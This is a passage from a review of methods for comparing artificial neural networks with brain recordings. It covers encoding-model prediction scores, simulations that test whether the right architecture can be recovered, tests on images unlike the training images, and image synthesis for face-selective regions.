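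Yet Nayebi and colleagues had reported in 2021 that networks of this kind predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. That is a nearly perfect score by the usual standard, although the networks had few grid cells and lacked separate grid-cell modules.

One explanation is the invariance to remixing. Three striped patterns, at 60 degrees to one another, add up to a pattern with peaks on a triangular lattice. A layer with only striped units could therefore predict a grid cell very well. Also, many neurons in the entorhinal cortex are not grid cells, so a summary score over all neurons may hardly change if the map predicts grid cells poorly.

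Schaeffer and colleagues instead proposed that networks with higher-dimensional activity score higher because they give the regression more independent signals to combine. They plotted dimensionality against the published scores for several types of network and found that the two rose together, but cautioned that this was not yet strong evidence. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, which Nayebi co-wrote, cites the same plot for the opposite conclusion, because one simple network in it combined a high score with low dimensionality. That exception shows that a high score does not require high dimensionality, but it does not refute the trend. The plot includes too few networks to establish either conclusion.

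#### Further evidence about the proxy

Other researchers have tested how much a high score guarantees by maximising the score directly. Cueva and co-authors (2024) took recordings from five experiments on monkeys and gradually altered artificial datasets to make them more similar to the recordings. When similarity was measured with linear regression or CKA, the artificial data could reach high scores without encoding the variables relevant to the monkeys' tasks. Procrustes distance, which allows rotations but not arbitrary stretching, gave different results. A later paper on the same method, *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, also concludes that high scores do not guarantee that task-relevant information is encoded as it is in the brain.

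This is a serious problem for claims about representational content, but the data were built to produce high scores. Networks trained on photographs, which are not built for that purpose, may rarely end up in such a state.

*How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) compared networks' neural and behavioural scores from Brain-Score and several other tests. The correlations between them were quite low and sometimes negative. They should be higher if neural predictivity is a good proxy for being brain-like in general, so the result supports the critics' view that a single number cannot represent overall quality. However, some of the disagreement could come from flaws in the behavioural tests.

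### Prediction as a necessary test

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* contains the most detailed defence of prediction. It answers the charge of Goodharting by arguing that scores should have kept rising if researchers had learned to game them. Instead, scores have levelled off or fallen on several benchmarks, and simple manipulations of a network do not produce a perfect match. The largest gains came with real advances in AI, such as networks trained to recognise objects and, later, networks that learn from unlabelled images.

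This is a good answer to the claim that people have gamed the benchmarks, but a weaker one to the claim that the scores are insensitive, because scores from a measure that cannot distinguish good networks would also level off. The paper's reply is that fitted measures and measures without a fit, such as RSA, generally favour the same kinds of network. This makes it less likely that the results are an artifact of regression, though strong components also dominate RSA, so the two types share at least one bias.

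The defenders' best argument is that models built by hand from features scientists understand have repeatedly failed to predict neural activity well. The paper's examples include Gabor filters in monkey V1 and models of the entorhinal cortex that contain only grid cells. These grid-cell models have the property that Schaeffer and colleagues found missing from the networks, yet they account for the area's activity less well than the networks do. So a model can contain a known feature of a circuit and still leave out most of what the circuit does.

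The developers of Brain-Score also used standards other than prediction. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) list predictivity first among their criteria for a model of the ventral stream, but add compactness and recurrence, meaning connections that feed a layer's output back into it. They also designed their network's areas in advance to correspond to V1, V2, V4 and IT, so they could not search for the best-scoring layer.

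*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of grid-cell theory, is similarly moderate. It calls the use of trained networks as models of neurons somewhat controversial, because in complex tasks the networks are often as confusing as the brain. But it considers the grid-cell literature a compelling case for their power when researchers combine them with clear experiments and thorough analysis. By this standard, Schaeffer and colleagues used networks well. They trained thousands of them under different conditions and found which choices produced grid cells, which a predictivity score had not shown.

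Prediction also has practical uses that require no interpretation. Kubilius and colleagues note that researchers have used networks to generate images that drive neurons in a monkey's visual system towards a desired response. *Brain-Model Evaluations* makes the stronger claim that a model that reliably predicts a system can also control it. However, in a 2026 conference abstract, *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues report that networks that predict neurons accurately vary greatly in how well the images they generate control those neurons.

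For claims about networks, prediction is most useful for ruling out a match between a layer and a brain region. If a layer matched the FFA up to an invertible linear transformation, a linear readout fitted on enough images would predict FFA responses close to the noise ceiling. If the readout stays far below the ceiling despite ample data, the layer does not match the FFA even in this weak sense, and any claim that the two correspond is wrong. A claim that the layer carries information about faces could still be true, since that information might be in a form that a linear readout cannot use.

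However, the test now excludes few networks on the standard benchmarks. *Brain-Model Evaluations* estimates that models reach about 90% of the agreement between individual brains in monkey IT and in human fMRI responses to natural images, and concludes that the field needs new benchmarks more than small gains on the old ones. Agreement between brains may also be too low a standard. Lampinen and colleagues note that two brains can compute the same feature in ways that do not map linearly onto each other. A network could then match the level of agreement between brains and still lack a feature that all the brains use.

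## Simulations in which the right answer is known

Researchers can use a simulation to check whether the best score goes to the right network. They take a network whose structure they know, treat its activations as if they were brain recordings, and score several candidate networks against them in the usual way. If the method works, the candidate with the same structure should score highest. This check isn't possible with real brain data, because nobody knows which network, if any, is right.

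Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran this test because neuroscientists had drawn conclusions about the brain's wiring from prediction scores. One study they cite argued for recurrent connections in the ventral stream, partly because recurrent networks predicted its activity better. Another found that networks without connections that branch or skip layers matched the brain better than networks with them, and took this as a sign that feedforward connections matter in the brain.

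### Recovering a known architecture

Han and colleagues use the term "target" for the network that stands in for the brain. They used six architectures. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. CORnet-S is recurrent, ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 divides the image into patches and alternately combines information across patches and across features.

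Each target had the same architecture and training images as one of the candidates. The two usually ended up with different weights because they started training from different random weights, but the MLP-Mixer target and its matching candidate had identical weights.

The researchers followed the standard procedure for fitting brain data, with the 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects that Brain-Score uses for V4 and IT. They sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, compressed each candidate layer with random weighted sums, and used ridge regression to predict each target unit from each compressed layer. For nested cross-validation, they held out test images with a five-fold outer split and chose the ridge penalty λ with a four-fold inner split of the remaining images. A candidate's score was the median correlation across target units, taken from its best layer.

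These conditions are easier than those of any real experiment, because the activations contain no noise and the right architecture is always among the candidates. Han and colleagues also estimate that sampling each layer as sparsely as electrodes sample a monkey's visual cortex would have given them between 1 and 200 units per layer instead of 3,000.

For most target layers, linear regression gave the right architecture the highest score. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong architecture scored higher, and for others the right one's lead was not statistically significant. The confusion between ResNet18 and CORnet-S was the most awkward error, because a researcher who had only ResNet18's activations could have concluded that the unknown system was recurrent, although ResNet18 has no recurrent connections.

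CKA, which fits no weights, ranked the right architecture first for every target. Some rivals scored almost as high, even when the matching candidate was the exact copy of MLP-Mixer, but the margins grew when the researchers used all of a target's units instead of 3,000. *System identification of neural systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2022), an earlier version of the study with five architectures, found that CKA began to make mistakes on some layers when it was computed from only 1% of the target's units. CKA may have an advantage partly because, unlike a fitted readout, it penalises features that the target lacks.

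Neuroscientists rarely expect any candidate network to match the brain exactly, so they are more likely to ask whether the brain works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. To simulate this question, Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three new targets (VGG13, ResNet34 and ViT-L/16), leaving each target's own architecture out of the candidates. Of the 54 target layers, 10 showed no significant difference between the two groups with regression, and 15 showed none with CKA. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks overlapped a lot, so a researcher who tested only one network of each kind could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. Regression did slightly better than CKA here, so neither measure is better for every question.

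### How the choice of images affects identification

Han and colleagues summarise how well a measure singles out the right architecture with an identifiability index:

index = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the score of the matching candidate and r is the average score of the others. If m is 0.8 and r is 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4 = 0.14. An index of 0 means that the matching candidate scored the same as the wrong candidates did on average.

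The researchers calculated the index for four sets of images: the synthetic objects, photographs from ImageNet, photographs collected from the web, and the textures and noise patterns that Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2. For every target, the index was lowest with textures and noise, even in the early layers, which would correspond to V1 and V2. The index also rose with depth, so late layers were easier to identify than early ones. It was at least as high with the web photographs as with the ImageNet ones, although all the targets had been trained on ImageNet.

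Han and colleagues conclude that more naturalistic images help to identify a network. But the number of images may also affect the result. The texture set had only 135 pictures, while the other sets had at least 3,000, and such a small set could lower the index by itself.

The index can also be high when a wrong candidate scores best, because it compares the right candidate's score with the average of the wrong ones. Suppose the right candidate scores 0.80, one wrong candidate scores 0.85 and the other four score 0.50. The wrong candidates average 0.57, so the index is 0.17, higher than in the first example.

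### Near-ties on real recordings

The same paper reports Brain-Score results for 15 networks, 11 convolutional and four transformers, on recordings from macaques. The standard deviation of the scores across networks was 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. Two networks picked at random from such a group would typically differ by only about 0.02 in IT. V1 was the exception, and the top three networks there were all VOneNets, whose designers built known properties of V1 into the first stage.

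These near-ties could mean that the networks model the brain equally well, or that the method cannot tell them apart. The simulations make the second explanation plausible but do not establish it. Regression picked out the right architecture for most layers, so a network that matched the brain might stand out if the recordings were as clean and plentiful as the simulated ones.

Another comparison by Han and colleagues suggests that a better network would have little room to score higher. AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, or slightly better, and the same was true of other networks. Two networks with the same architecture and training images therefore do not predict each other perfectly. If a network's predictions of a brain area fall short by a similar amount, that is not evidence that its architecture is wrong.

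### Later tests with other networks

All the networks in the 2023 simulations date from 2021 or earlier. In *Dynamics Based Neural Encoding with Inter-Intra Region Connectivity*, Gamal, Ehab and colleagues (2024) extended the design to networks that process video. They tested whether regression scores could distinguish targets trained on single images from targets trained on video clips. The test used four targets, candidates drawn from more than 35 networks, and 1,000 short videos.

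For both transformer targets, the candidate group matching the target's type, image or video, scored higher. The results were weaker for the convolutional targets. For the image network ResNet-50, the image group scored higher on average, but significantly so in only three layers. For its video counterpart, the video group scored significantly higher in all but the early layers. Gamal and colleagues conclude that identification works "to a certain level", similar to what Han and colleagues found for architecture.

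In a related test that needs no target, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, compared 35 ImageNet-trained networks with one another. They sorted the networks into six families by architecture and by whether training had used labels. A measure that is sensitive to these differences should give two networks from the same family a higher similarity than two from different families. RSA did so in 93% of such comparisons and linear regression in 81%, where chance would be 50%. Two measures stricter than regression, Procrustes alignment and a method that pairs up single units, both reached about 90%.

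One would expect this ordering if a free linear map hides differences by remixing units. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in brain data. They checked whether each measure gave a higher similarity score to the same visual region in two NSD participants than to two different regions. RSA and the unit-pairing method separated the regions better than linear regression did.

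### Recovering a network from simulated human judgments

The simulations with network targets leave out noise, which limits every real experiment. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) added a realistic amount of noise. They used human behaviour instead of brain recordings because noise in behaviour is easier to imitate. Their data were 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictured objects is the odd one out.

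To predict these choices, they took the activations X in a network's last representational layer and fitted a linear transformation W. The similarity of two images is the inner product of their transformed activations:

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

The more alike images b and c are, the more likely a is to be the odd one out:

p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

T controls how random the choices are. If S/T is 1 for the pair b and c and 0 for the other two pairs, the probability of choosing a is 58%. As T grows, this probability approaches one in three.

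Each simulation had four steps:

1. Fit one of 20 networks to the human judgments, and set T so that its choices vary as much as people's do. (A person agrees with the majority of other people 67.8% of the time.)
2. Draw simulated choices from this network for new sets of three images.
3. Fit all 20 networks to the simulated choices from scratch, including the one that generated them.
4. Test them on images left out of the fit, and check whether the generating network predicts the choices best.

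Avitan and Golan ran 600 simulations for each of 18 dataset sizes. Guessing would find the right network 5% of the time. The method found it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training judgments, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Adding ten more networks, including recent ones trained on images and text, such as SigLIP 2, lowered that last rate to about 70%. In this larger set, the selected network had the right type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) in only 70% of simulations.

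The errors were systematic. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 often scored highest when another network had generated the data. Reducing every network to 500 components did not reduce the errors, so large networks did not score highest simply because they had more weights to fit.

Avitan and Golan found instead that a network was harder to recover if fitting it to the human judgments had greatly changed the distances between its response patterns. This change was smallest for the CLIP network (0.17, where 0 means no change) and largest for Inception-ResNet-v2 (0.62). The fitting procedure penalises departures from a network's original representation, which probably favours networks that were already close to human judgments. Networks were also harder to recover if they had a high effective dimensionality after the fit.

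#### Accuracy against identification

One could choose the type of fit that best predicts people's judgments. The table averages the 20 networks' published accuracies on the real human judgments, where guessing would score 33%.

| What the fit can change | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.2% | 16.8 points |
| The weight of each unit | 49.4% | 15.9 points |
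| Any linear map to 30 dimensions | 55.7% | 8.2 points |
| Any linear map to as many dimensions as the layer has units | 55.5% | 8.9 points |

Remixing the units raised accuracy by about 12 points over no fit but halved the gap between the best and worst networks. When Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with different types of fit, the networks predicted the choices better with more flexible fits, but the right network won less often. A researcher who always prefers the most accurate fit therefore gives up some ability to tell networks apart. In this case, the most flexible fit was no more accurate on average than a map to 30 dimensions.

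One way to restrict the fit is to allow only the remixing needed to match one animal's brain to another's. Knowledge of anatomy can also help, at least when researchers build a model of a circuit directly. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a test on a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit, in which one group of neurons depends on input from another. A model without structural constraints missed this input and relied on false recurrent connections within the first group, while a model with them recovered the true connections, including their signs and relative strengths.

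The recovery rates from the behavioural study do not carry over to encoding models. An odd-one-out judgment is one choice among three, whereas a brain scan gives thousands of numbers for each image, with noise that voxels may share. Avitan and Golan say that their results cannot show how large the problem is for brain data. Fitting every generating network to the same human judgments made the networks more alike, and so harder to tell apart. But the test was also easier than a real study, because the right network was always among the candidates, and in a real study no candidate is a human brain.

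### Identifying an architecture and identifying content

These simulations mostly test whether a score can be used to infer how a network is built or trained, not what its layers represent. Suppose CORnet-S, which is recurrent, gets the best score on a layer of ResNet18, and this layer carries information about faces. We would be wrong to conclude that ResNet18 is recurrent, but CORnet-S could still carry information about faces, because both networks learned to recognise objects from the same photographs and may have learned the same features. Chen and Bonner's finding that networks with different architectures share some dimensions makes this more plausible.

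A comparison's failure to identify the right architecture is therefore no evidence that two networks represent different information. It does count against claims about mechanism, such as concluding that a brain area uses recurrence because recurrent networks predict it best. It also weakens claims that a network and the brain share more than information, such as the claim that they compute features in the same way.

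The errors also do not show that the networks share content. Wu and colleagues leave open whether linear regression separates families poorly because the families have converged on similar information or because the measure is too insensitive. The scores would be similar in either case, so they cannot be used alone to tell which explanation is correct.

A simulation could directly test claims about what a network represents if it used networks whose representations are known. For example, researchers could train two networks with the same architecture, one on ordinary photographs and the other on the same collection without any pictures of faces. They would first confirm, with a controlled set of images, that only the first network had learned to distinguish faces from other objects. They could then use each network to predict the responses of face-selective units in a third. If both predicted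 those responses about equally well, a high score would be poor evidence that a network has a face feature.

Mehta and colleagues' program predicted FFA responses fairly well without a face detector, which gives some reason to expect a small difference. Repeating the experiment with many pairs of networks would show how much more often a network with a face feature reaches a given score than one without.

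## Tests on images unlike those used for fitting

Suppose a voxel responds only to faces, and a network layer has a feature for skin texture but none for faces. In ordinary photographs, most faces come with visible skin, and most pictures without a face show no skin. The table gives the numbers for one such collection and for a second in which a researcher has made faces and skin texture independent.

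| Type of image | Ordinary photographs | Balanced images |
|---|---|---|
| Face with skin texture | 95 | 50 |
| Face without skin texture, such as a line drawing | 5 | 50 |
| Skin texture without a face, such as a forearm | 5 | 50 |
| Neither | 95 | 50 |

In the photographs, the correlation between faces and skin texture is

(95 × 95 − 5 × 5) / (100 × 100) = 0.9

A linear readout of this layer can only rescale the texture feature and add a constant. Neither changes the size of a correlation, so the predictions also correlate at 0.9 with the voxel's responses. If the researcher fits the weights on half of the photographs and tests them on the other half, the held-out correlation is again about 0.9, because both halves have the same mix of images. More photographs would only make the estimate more precise. The layer does predict a face-selective voxel very well, but the researcher could wrongly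 conclude from this that the layer has a face feature.

With the same weights, the correlation on the balanced images is (50 × 50 − 50 × 50) / (100 × 100) = 0. Both collections contain the same four types of image, but the face and texture explanations make different predictions for only 10 of the 200 photographs, compared with 100 of the 200 balanced images.

A test with new images can rule out only the rival explanations that the images were chosen to separate. For example, choosing images in which faces and skin texture vary independently does not separate faces from round outlines or from the bodies attached to them.

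### How closely NSD test images resemble the training images

A readout that relies on a stand-in feature is most likely to go unnoticed when the test images closely resemble the training images. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, found this close resemblance in the NSD. They represented each photograph by the CLIP text features of its captions and plotted these so that similar ones lay close together. The photographs formed about 40 clusters, each describable by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", and the training and test images overlapped considerably. Using a separate measure of perceptual similarity, they also found training images that matched the test images in layout as well as in subject.

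Shirakawa and colleagues studied image reconstruction, which works in the opposite direction to an encoding model. A fitted mapping predicts image features from brain activity, and a generator turns those features into a picture. To test the mapping on unfamiliar subjects, they removed one cluster of images from the training data, such as the skiing pictures, and tested the mapping on that cluster. Accuracy at identifying the correct cluster from the predicted features was often 0%. A control mapping, fitted on equally many images but with the cluster left in, did much better. In effect, the original mapping had learned to sort brain activity into categories from its training set.

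The finding about the photographs applies directly to encoding studies, which use the same photographs and often a similar split. The failure rates do not, because they come from a mapping in the other direction. The mathematical explanation carries over in part. Shirakawa and colleagues show that the features predicted by ridge regression are always a weighted sum of the training images' features. By the same algebra, an encoding model's prediction for a voxel is

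ŷ = Σᵢ mᵢ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the voxel's response to training image i, and mᵢ depends on how the layer's activations to the new image relate to its activations to the training images. For a new tennis photograph, the training photographs of tennis tend to receive large weights, which brings the prediction close to the voxel's usual response to tennis. A readout could score well by reproducing some 40 typical responses, whatever it is about tennis photographs that drives the voxel. For a single voxel, the formula doesn't limit the prediction itself, since the weights can be negative and can add up to any value.

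Category differences can account for much of a held-out score. For *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) scanned four people while they viewed 185 images, each at least 20 times. They predicted the average response of the FFA, the EBA and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds to scenes. Predictions read out from ResNet-50 correlated with held-out responses at 0.82 on average. Among images of the same category, such as only faces or only objects, the average fell to 0.39. Some decline is normal, because responses vary less within a category. The predictions were also more accurate than guesses made from the images by professors who study these regions, which correlated at 0.77 overall and 0.23 within categories. The network therefore captured more than category membership,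 but the overall score is a poor measure of how much more.

Encoding researchers could reverse the cluster test without new scans by fitting a readout on data that excludes tennis photographs and then predicting the responses to them. A failure would not necessarily mean that linear fits generalise poorly overall. In the reconstruction study, an older method based on the object-recognition network VGG19 worked fairly well on a dataset designed to keep training and test categories apart, and even on simple geometric shapes.

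### Synthetic images and V4 neurons

Leaving out a cluster still tests the readout on photographs. Ren and Bashivan (2024) made a larger change of images in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, using existing V4 recordings from three macaques that had viewed two kinds of grey-scale image. Each of the 640 naturalistic images showed a computer-rendered object, such as a car or a face, on an unrelated photographic background. The synthetic images contained curves and textures but no nameable objects. The experimenters had generated them with an AlexNet-based encoding model, either to drive one recording site strongly or to drive it while suppressing the others.

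Ren and Bashivan fitted readouts from 38 networks on the naturalistic images and tested them on held-out naturalistic images and on the synthetic ones. Correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 for naturalistic images and from 0.35 to 0.61 for synthetic ones, so every network did worse on the synthetic images. Noise is unlikely to explain the gap because the analysis included only sites that responded consistently to repeats of the same image.

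Sites differed widely around the average. On naturalistic images, the correlation for the ResNet-50 readouts was above 0.6 at 85% of sites and below 0.4 at none. On synthetic images, it was above 0.6 at only 38% of sites and below 0.4 at 40%. The gap between the two image types was smaller in one monkey, perhaps because many of the synthetic images it saw covered less of the screen or because its recorded neurons responded to more peripheral parts of the visual field.

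For 33 of the networks, Ren and Bashivan compared the neural scores with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, artistic renditions, sketches, corrupted photographs and photographs selected because they mislead classifiers. None of these accuracies correlated significantly with the scores on either kind of image.

The five best networks on the synthetic images had all been trained to resist adversarial images. However, the amount of resistance did not correlate significantly with the synthetic score, and moderate adversarial training worked better than the strongest. All 12 adversarially trained networks were versions of ResNet-50, so it is unclear whether the benefit extends to other architectures. Momentum Contrast, a method for learning from unlabelled images, also raised the synthetic score substantially but gave no significant advantage on naturalistic images, so an ordinary test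 would not have revealed its benefit.

#### Whether the layer or the readout is at fault

Poor predictions for new images can mean that the layer lacks the feature that drives the neuron, or that the fit gave this feature too little weight. To see how the second problem arises, add a weak face feature to the layer in the opening example. Let the texture feature have a variance of 100 and the face feature a variance of 1, with the same correlation of 0.9 in photographs. With 100 training images and a ridge penalty of 100, the prediction is

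ŷ = 0.74t + 0.17f

where t and f are texture and face, each on a standard scale. This prediction correlates with the voxel at 0.93 in photographs but at only 0.22 in the balanced images. The layer contains a feature that would predict the voxel perfectly, but the fit relies mostly on texture because texture is stronger and nearly always agrees with the face feature in photographs. A failure on new images is therefore evidence against the fitted readout, and only weak evidence that the layer lacks the content.

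Refitting on the new images can help distinguish these possibilities. When Ren and Bashivan fitted ResNet-50's readouts to the synthetic images, the readouts predicted responses to synthetic images better, but they predicted responses to naturalistic images poorly. The layers therefore contained much of the information needed for either kind of image, but the two fits used it differently.

This result is evidence against a match between V4 and the network up to a linear transformation. If each V4 response were a fixed weighted sum of a layer's units, one set of weights would work for both kinds of image. But a fit on a few hundred images might not find those weights even if they exist, so the result does not rule out a match.

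The new images also changed which layer predicted responses best. For many sites, ResNet-50's first layer predicted responses to naturalistic images almost as well as the best layer did. On synthetic images, later layers often did much better, and the best layer was on average 1.29 layers later. A layer map based only on photographs, like those from FactorTopy, might therefore place a brain area at too early a stage. Accurately predicting V4 responses to photographs is also little evidence that a layer has complex features, because simple features predict them nearly as well.

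Models with nearly equal scores can have different readouts. Ren and Bashivan selected models whose scores for the same site differed by no more than 2% and correlated their predictions image by image. Some pairs agreed closely and others did not. Two models that disagree could support different conclusions about what drives the site, and their scores on ordinary test images give no reason to choose between them.

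### Synthetic images for the NSD participants

A comparable test now exists for human fMRI. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (Gifford, Cichy and colleagues, 2026), the eight NSD participants viewed 284 images in an additional session. These included 112 spiral gratings, 64 images of coloured noise and 40 single words. The rest were other kinds of noise, a few scenes, altered scenes, and images that varied in contrast or in how much of their spatial structure remained.

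Gifford and colleagues fitted a linear readout that predicted responses to the original NSD photographs from 250 principal components of AlexNet's activations. They then tested it on held-out photographs and on the new images, dividing each score by the noise ceiling for those responses. The readout explained significantly less of the explainable variance for the new images than for the held-out photographs. Poor recordings do not account for the drop, because signal made up roughly 36% to 80% of single-trial variance in the new session, compared with 20% to 60% in the original data.

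The paper also reports that the synthetic images revealed differences between encoding models that held-out photographs did not, and that models failed more badly the further the test data were from the training data. These findings agree with the V4 results, which came from a different species and a different recording method.

The dataset has no separate class of face images, and its signal is strongest in early visual cortex, so it is poorly suited to testing whether a layer encodes faces. It could, however, help test Chen, Ahn and Tsao's suggestion that food prototypes predict responses in the visual word form area because food pictures resemble strings of letters. If they are right, their readout should also predict the strong responses that the dataset's single words evoked in this area when they appeared at the centre of gaze.

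### Changing only the background

Synthetic images differ from photographs in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a failure. A controlled test changes only one property. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, changed the background, using macaque IT recordings from Brain-Score. The monkeys had viewed objects from eight categories on random backgrounds. Some images showed the same object from the same angle on different backgrounds, so the test required no new recordings.

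The researchers fitted a readout with Brain-Score's code and kept 168 pairs of images for testing. In the control condition, the network received the same image the monkey saw. In the swap condition, it received an image of the same object in the same pose on a different background, and the researchers compared its prediction with the monkey's response to the original image. The swap reduced the explained variance by more than half in all four networks they tested.

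Brain-Score's designers chose random backgrounds so that the score would reflect object recognition. The swap is good evidence that much of the score depends on parts of the image other than the object. A researcher who takes a high IT score as a sign that a layer represents objects could be misinterpreting predictions that depend on grass or sky.

Malhotra and Bowers also conclude that good predictions are a poor measure of alignment between networks and IT. The swap alone does not establish this, because IT neurons may themselves respond to backgrounds. Suppose a neuron's response is the sum of an object part and an independent background part, and the object part accounts for a share s of the variance. A perfect model of this neuron explains all the variance in the control condition. In the swap condition, the correlation between its prediction and the response is s, so it explains s²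 of the variance. If s is 0.7, even the perfect model explains only 49%. A network that ignored backgrounds would predict the neuron equally well in both conditions, but it would be a worse model of the neuron.

The experiment therefore undermines a content claim about objects more than a correspondence claim about IT. Even the predictions that remain accurate after the swap may not depend on recognising the object. Malhotra and Bowers point out that these predictions could come from the object's surface texture, which is the same on both backgrounds.

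### A mouse model that predicted new kinds of stimulus

Encoding models do not always fail badly outside their training images. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, fitted a network to recordings from mouse visual cortex and tested it on stimuli not used in training. They first trained the network's main part, the core, on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and, for each of four new mice, fitted only a readout and the parts that handle eye position and behaviour, using between 4 and 76 minutes of natural video.

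The tests in the new mice included still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of natural video were enough to reach a median noise-corrected correlation above 0.55. Models trained from scratch on each mouse needed more than an hour to do as well.

Wang and colleagues also compared the orientations that the real and simulated neurons preferred. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest predicted orientation tuning, the median difference in preferred angle was 4 degrees. It rose to 7 degrees when they widened the group to 43% of the neurons. Predicting a neuron's preferred angle is a stricter test than a correlation over many images, because a specific error in the model would show up as a wrong angle.

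Natural stimuli can therefore be enough to train a model that predicts responses to quite different stimuli. The amount of data probably matters a lot, since even the models trained on single mice improved with more video. The V4 readouts had only 640 naturalistic images.

This success does little to support using brain data to interpret networks like CLIP or ResNet-50, because the core learned its features from mouse neurons and those networks were trained without brain data. The test stimuli were also mostly simple patterns, so the results do not show whether a model can separate faces from the things that usually appear with them.

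### Searching for images with high predicted responses

An encoding model can also help researchers find informative test images. They run many images through it and look at those with the highest predicted responses. In the opening example, a forearm would rank as high as a portrait, so researchers with a large enough collection would soon discover the texture feature.

Ratan Murty and colleagues searched about 3.5 million photographs with their ResNet-50 readouts. For each region, they inspected the 5,000 with the highest predictions and another 200 spread over the top 100,000. All of them showed the expected category (faces for the FFA, bodies for the EBA and places for the PPA). When they removed the collections devoted to faces and to places, the FFA readout's top 5,000 photographs still all contained faces.

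The researchers wanted to test whether these brain regions are as selective as neuroscientists think. If a photograph without a face had ranked near the top in predicted FFA response, they would have scanned people looking at it. They found none, so they made no new recordings. The evidence about the FFA is indirect because the search would miss any image that drives the region strongly but receives a low prediction.

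The evidence about ResNet-50 is more direct, because only the network and the fitted weights determine the ranking. Some weighted sum of the network's activations ranks faces above everything else in a huge collection of images. This supports a claim about what the network represents much better than a held-out correlation on 185 images does, and it would remain true even if the FFA turned out to respond to something else. However, the result applies only to photographs, where several simple cues together might identify faces. The program of Mehta and colleagues, which has no face detector, also ranked faces and people highest in a much smaller set of images.

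Ratan Murty and colleagues also covered random parts of each image with 2,000 different masks and recorded how the predicted response changed. For the FFA, the eyes and nose contributed most, so the readout relies more on parts of the face itself than on things that accompany it, such as hair or earrings. This again describes the readout, and the researchers recommend testing such findings with real brain measurements.

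The most instructive result for interpreting networks came from a control experiment that replaced the FFA with units from a late layer of AlexNet. The researchers selected units that responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes and objects, as they had done to locate the FFA in people. They fitted a ResNet-50 readout to the units' average response to the 185 images and repeated the search. This time, 85% of the top images were not faces. Although the units had passed a standard test for face selectivity, "face unit" was probably a poor name for them. The 85% comes from ResNet-50's predictions, which could be checked by running AlexNet on the same photographs and measuring the units' responses directly.

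### Generating images instead of choosing them

A search can only find images already in the collection. Researchers can instead generate an image and adjust it step by step to raise the predicted response. This allows a more demanding test, but only if someone then records brain responses to the generated image.

Ratan Murty and colleagues generated images with BigGAN, a network that produces realistic pictures, and the results were easy to recognise as faces, bodies and places. Bladon and Bent point out that a face might appear because such a generator has learned to draw faces, even if the encoding model's preference is less specific. They therefore adjusted the image directly, without a generator, to maximise the responses predicted by TRIBE v2. This encoding model uses activations from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on videos.

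The researchers made five images for each of seven brain regions. From V1 to V4, the patterns in the images became larger and more organised. All five FFA images contained parts of faces, such as eyes or a nose. The PPA images were parallel lines that the researchers could not confidently identify as scenes. For the main figure, they replaced one FFA image with the clearest face the method had produced, so the figure makes the typical result look somewhat more face-like than it was.

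The predicted response to the best FFA image was 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a drawing of one and −0.020 for random noise. The comparison is rough because it includes only one photograph, but a feature that simply detected the presence of a face should not respond four times as strongly to a distorted face as to a real one. Bladon and Bent also generated a colour version that was covered in fine artificial texture, yet its predicted response was 0.343, almost the same as for the grey one. They warn that such images may exploit quirks of the combined model and are risky evidence of what a brain region encodes.

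No one recorded brain responses to these images, so it is unknown whether the FFA would respond to them. They are evidence about V-JEPA 2 and the fitted readout together. The readout clearly gives weight to features that respond to parts of faces, but the images alone don't show which of V-JEPA 2's features these are, or whether the network needs them for its own task.

#### Generated images tested in new recordings

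Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, scanned people while they viewed images of this kind. The encoding model combined about 78,000 features from many layers of Inception V3, an object-recognition network, with weights fitted to brain responses to film clips. Starting from random noise, the researchers adjusted each image 2,500 times to raise the predicted response of a voxel or a whole region.

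The researchers only inspected the images for single voxels. In known regions, these images matched expectations, with bright patches in the right part of the visual field for V2 and facial features for face regions. Based on the images, there may also be a group of body-selective voxels just behind the PPA. This would be a new finding, and the researchers say it needs an experiment to confirm it.

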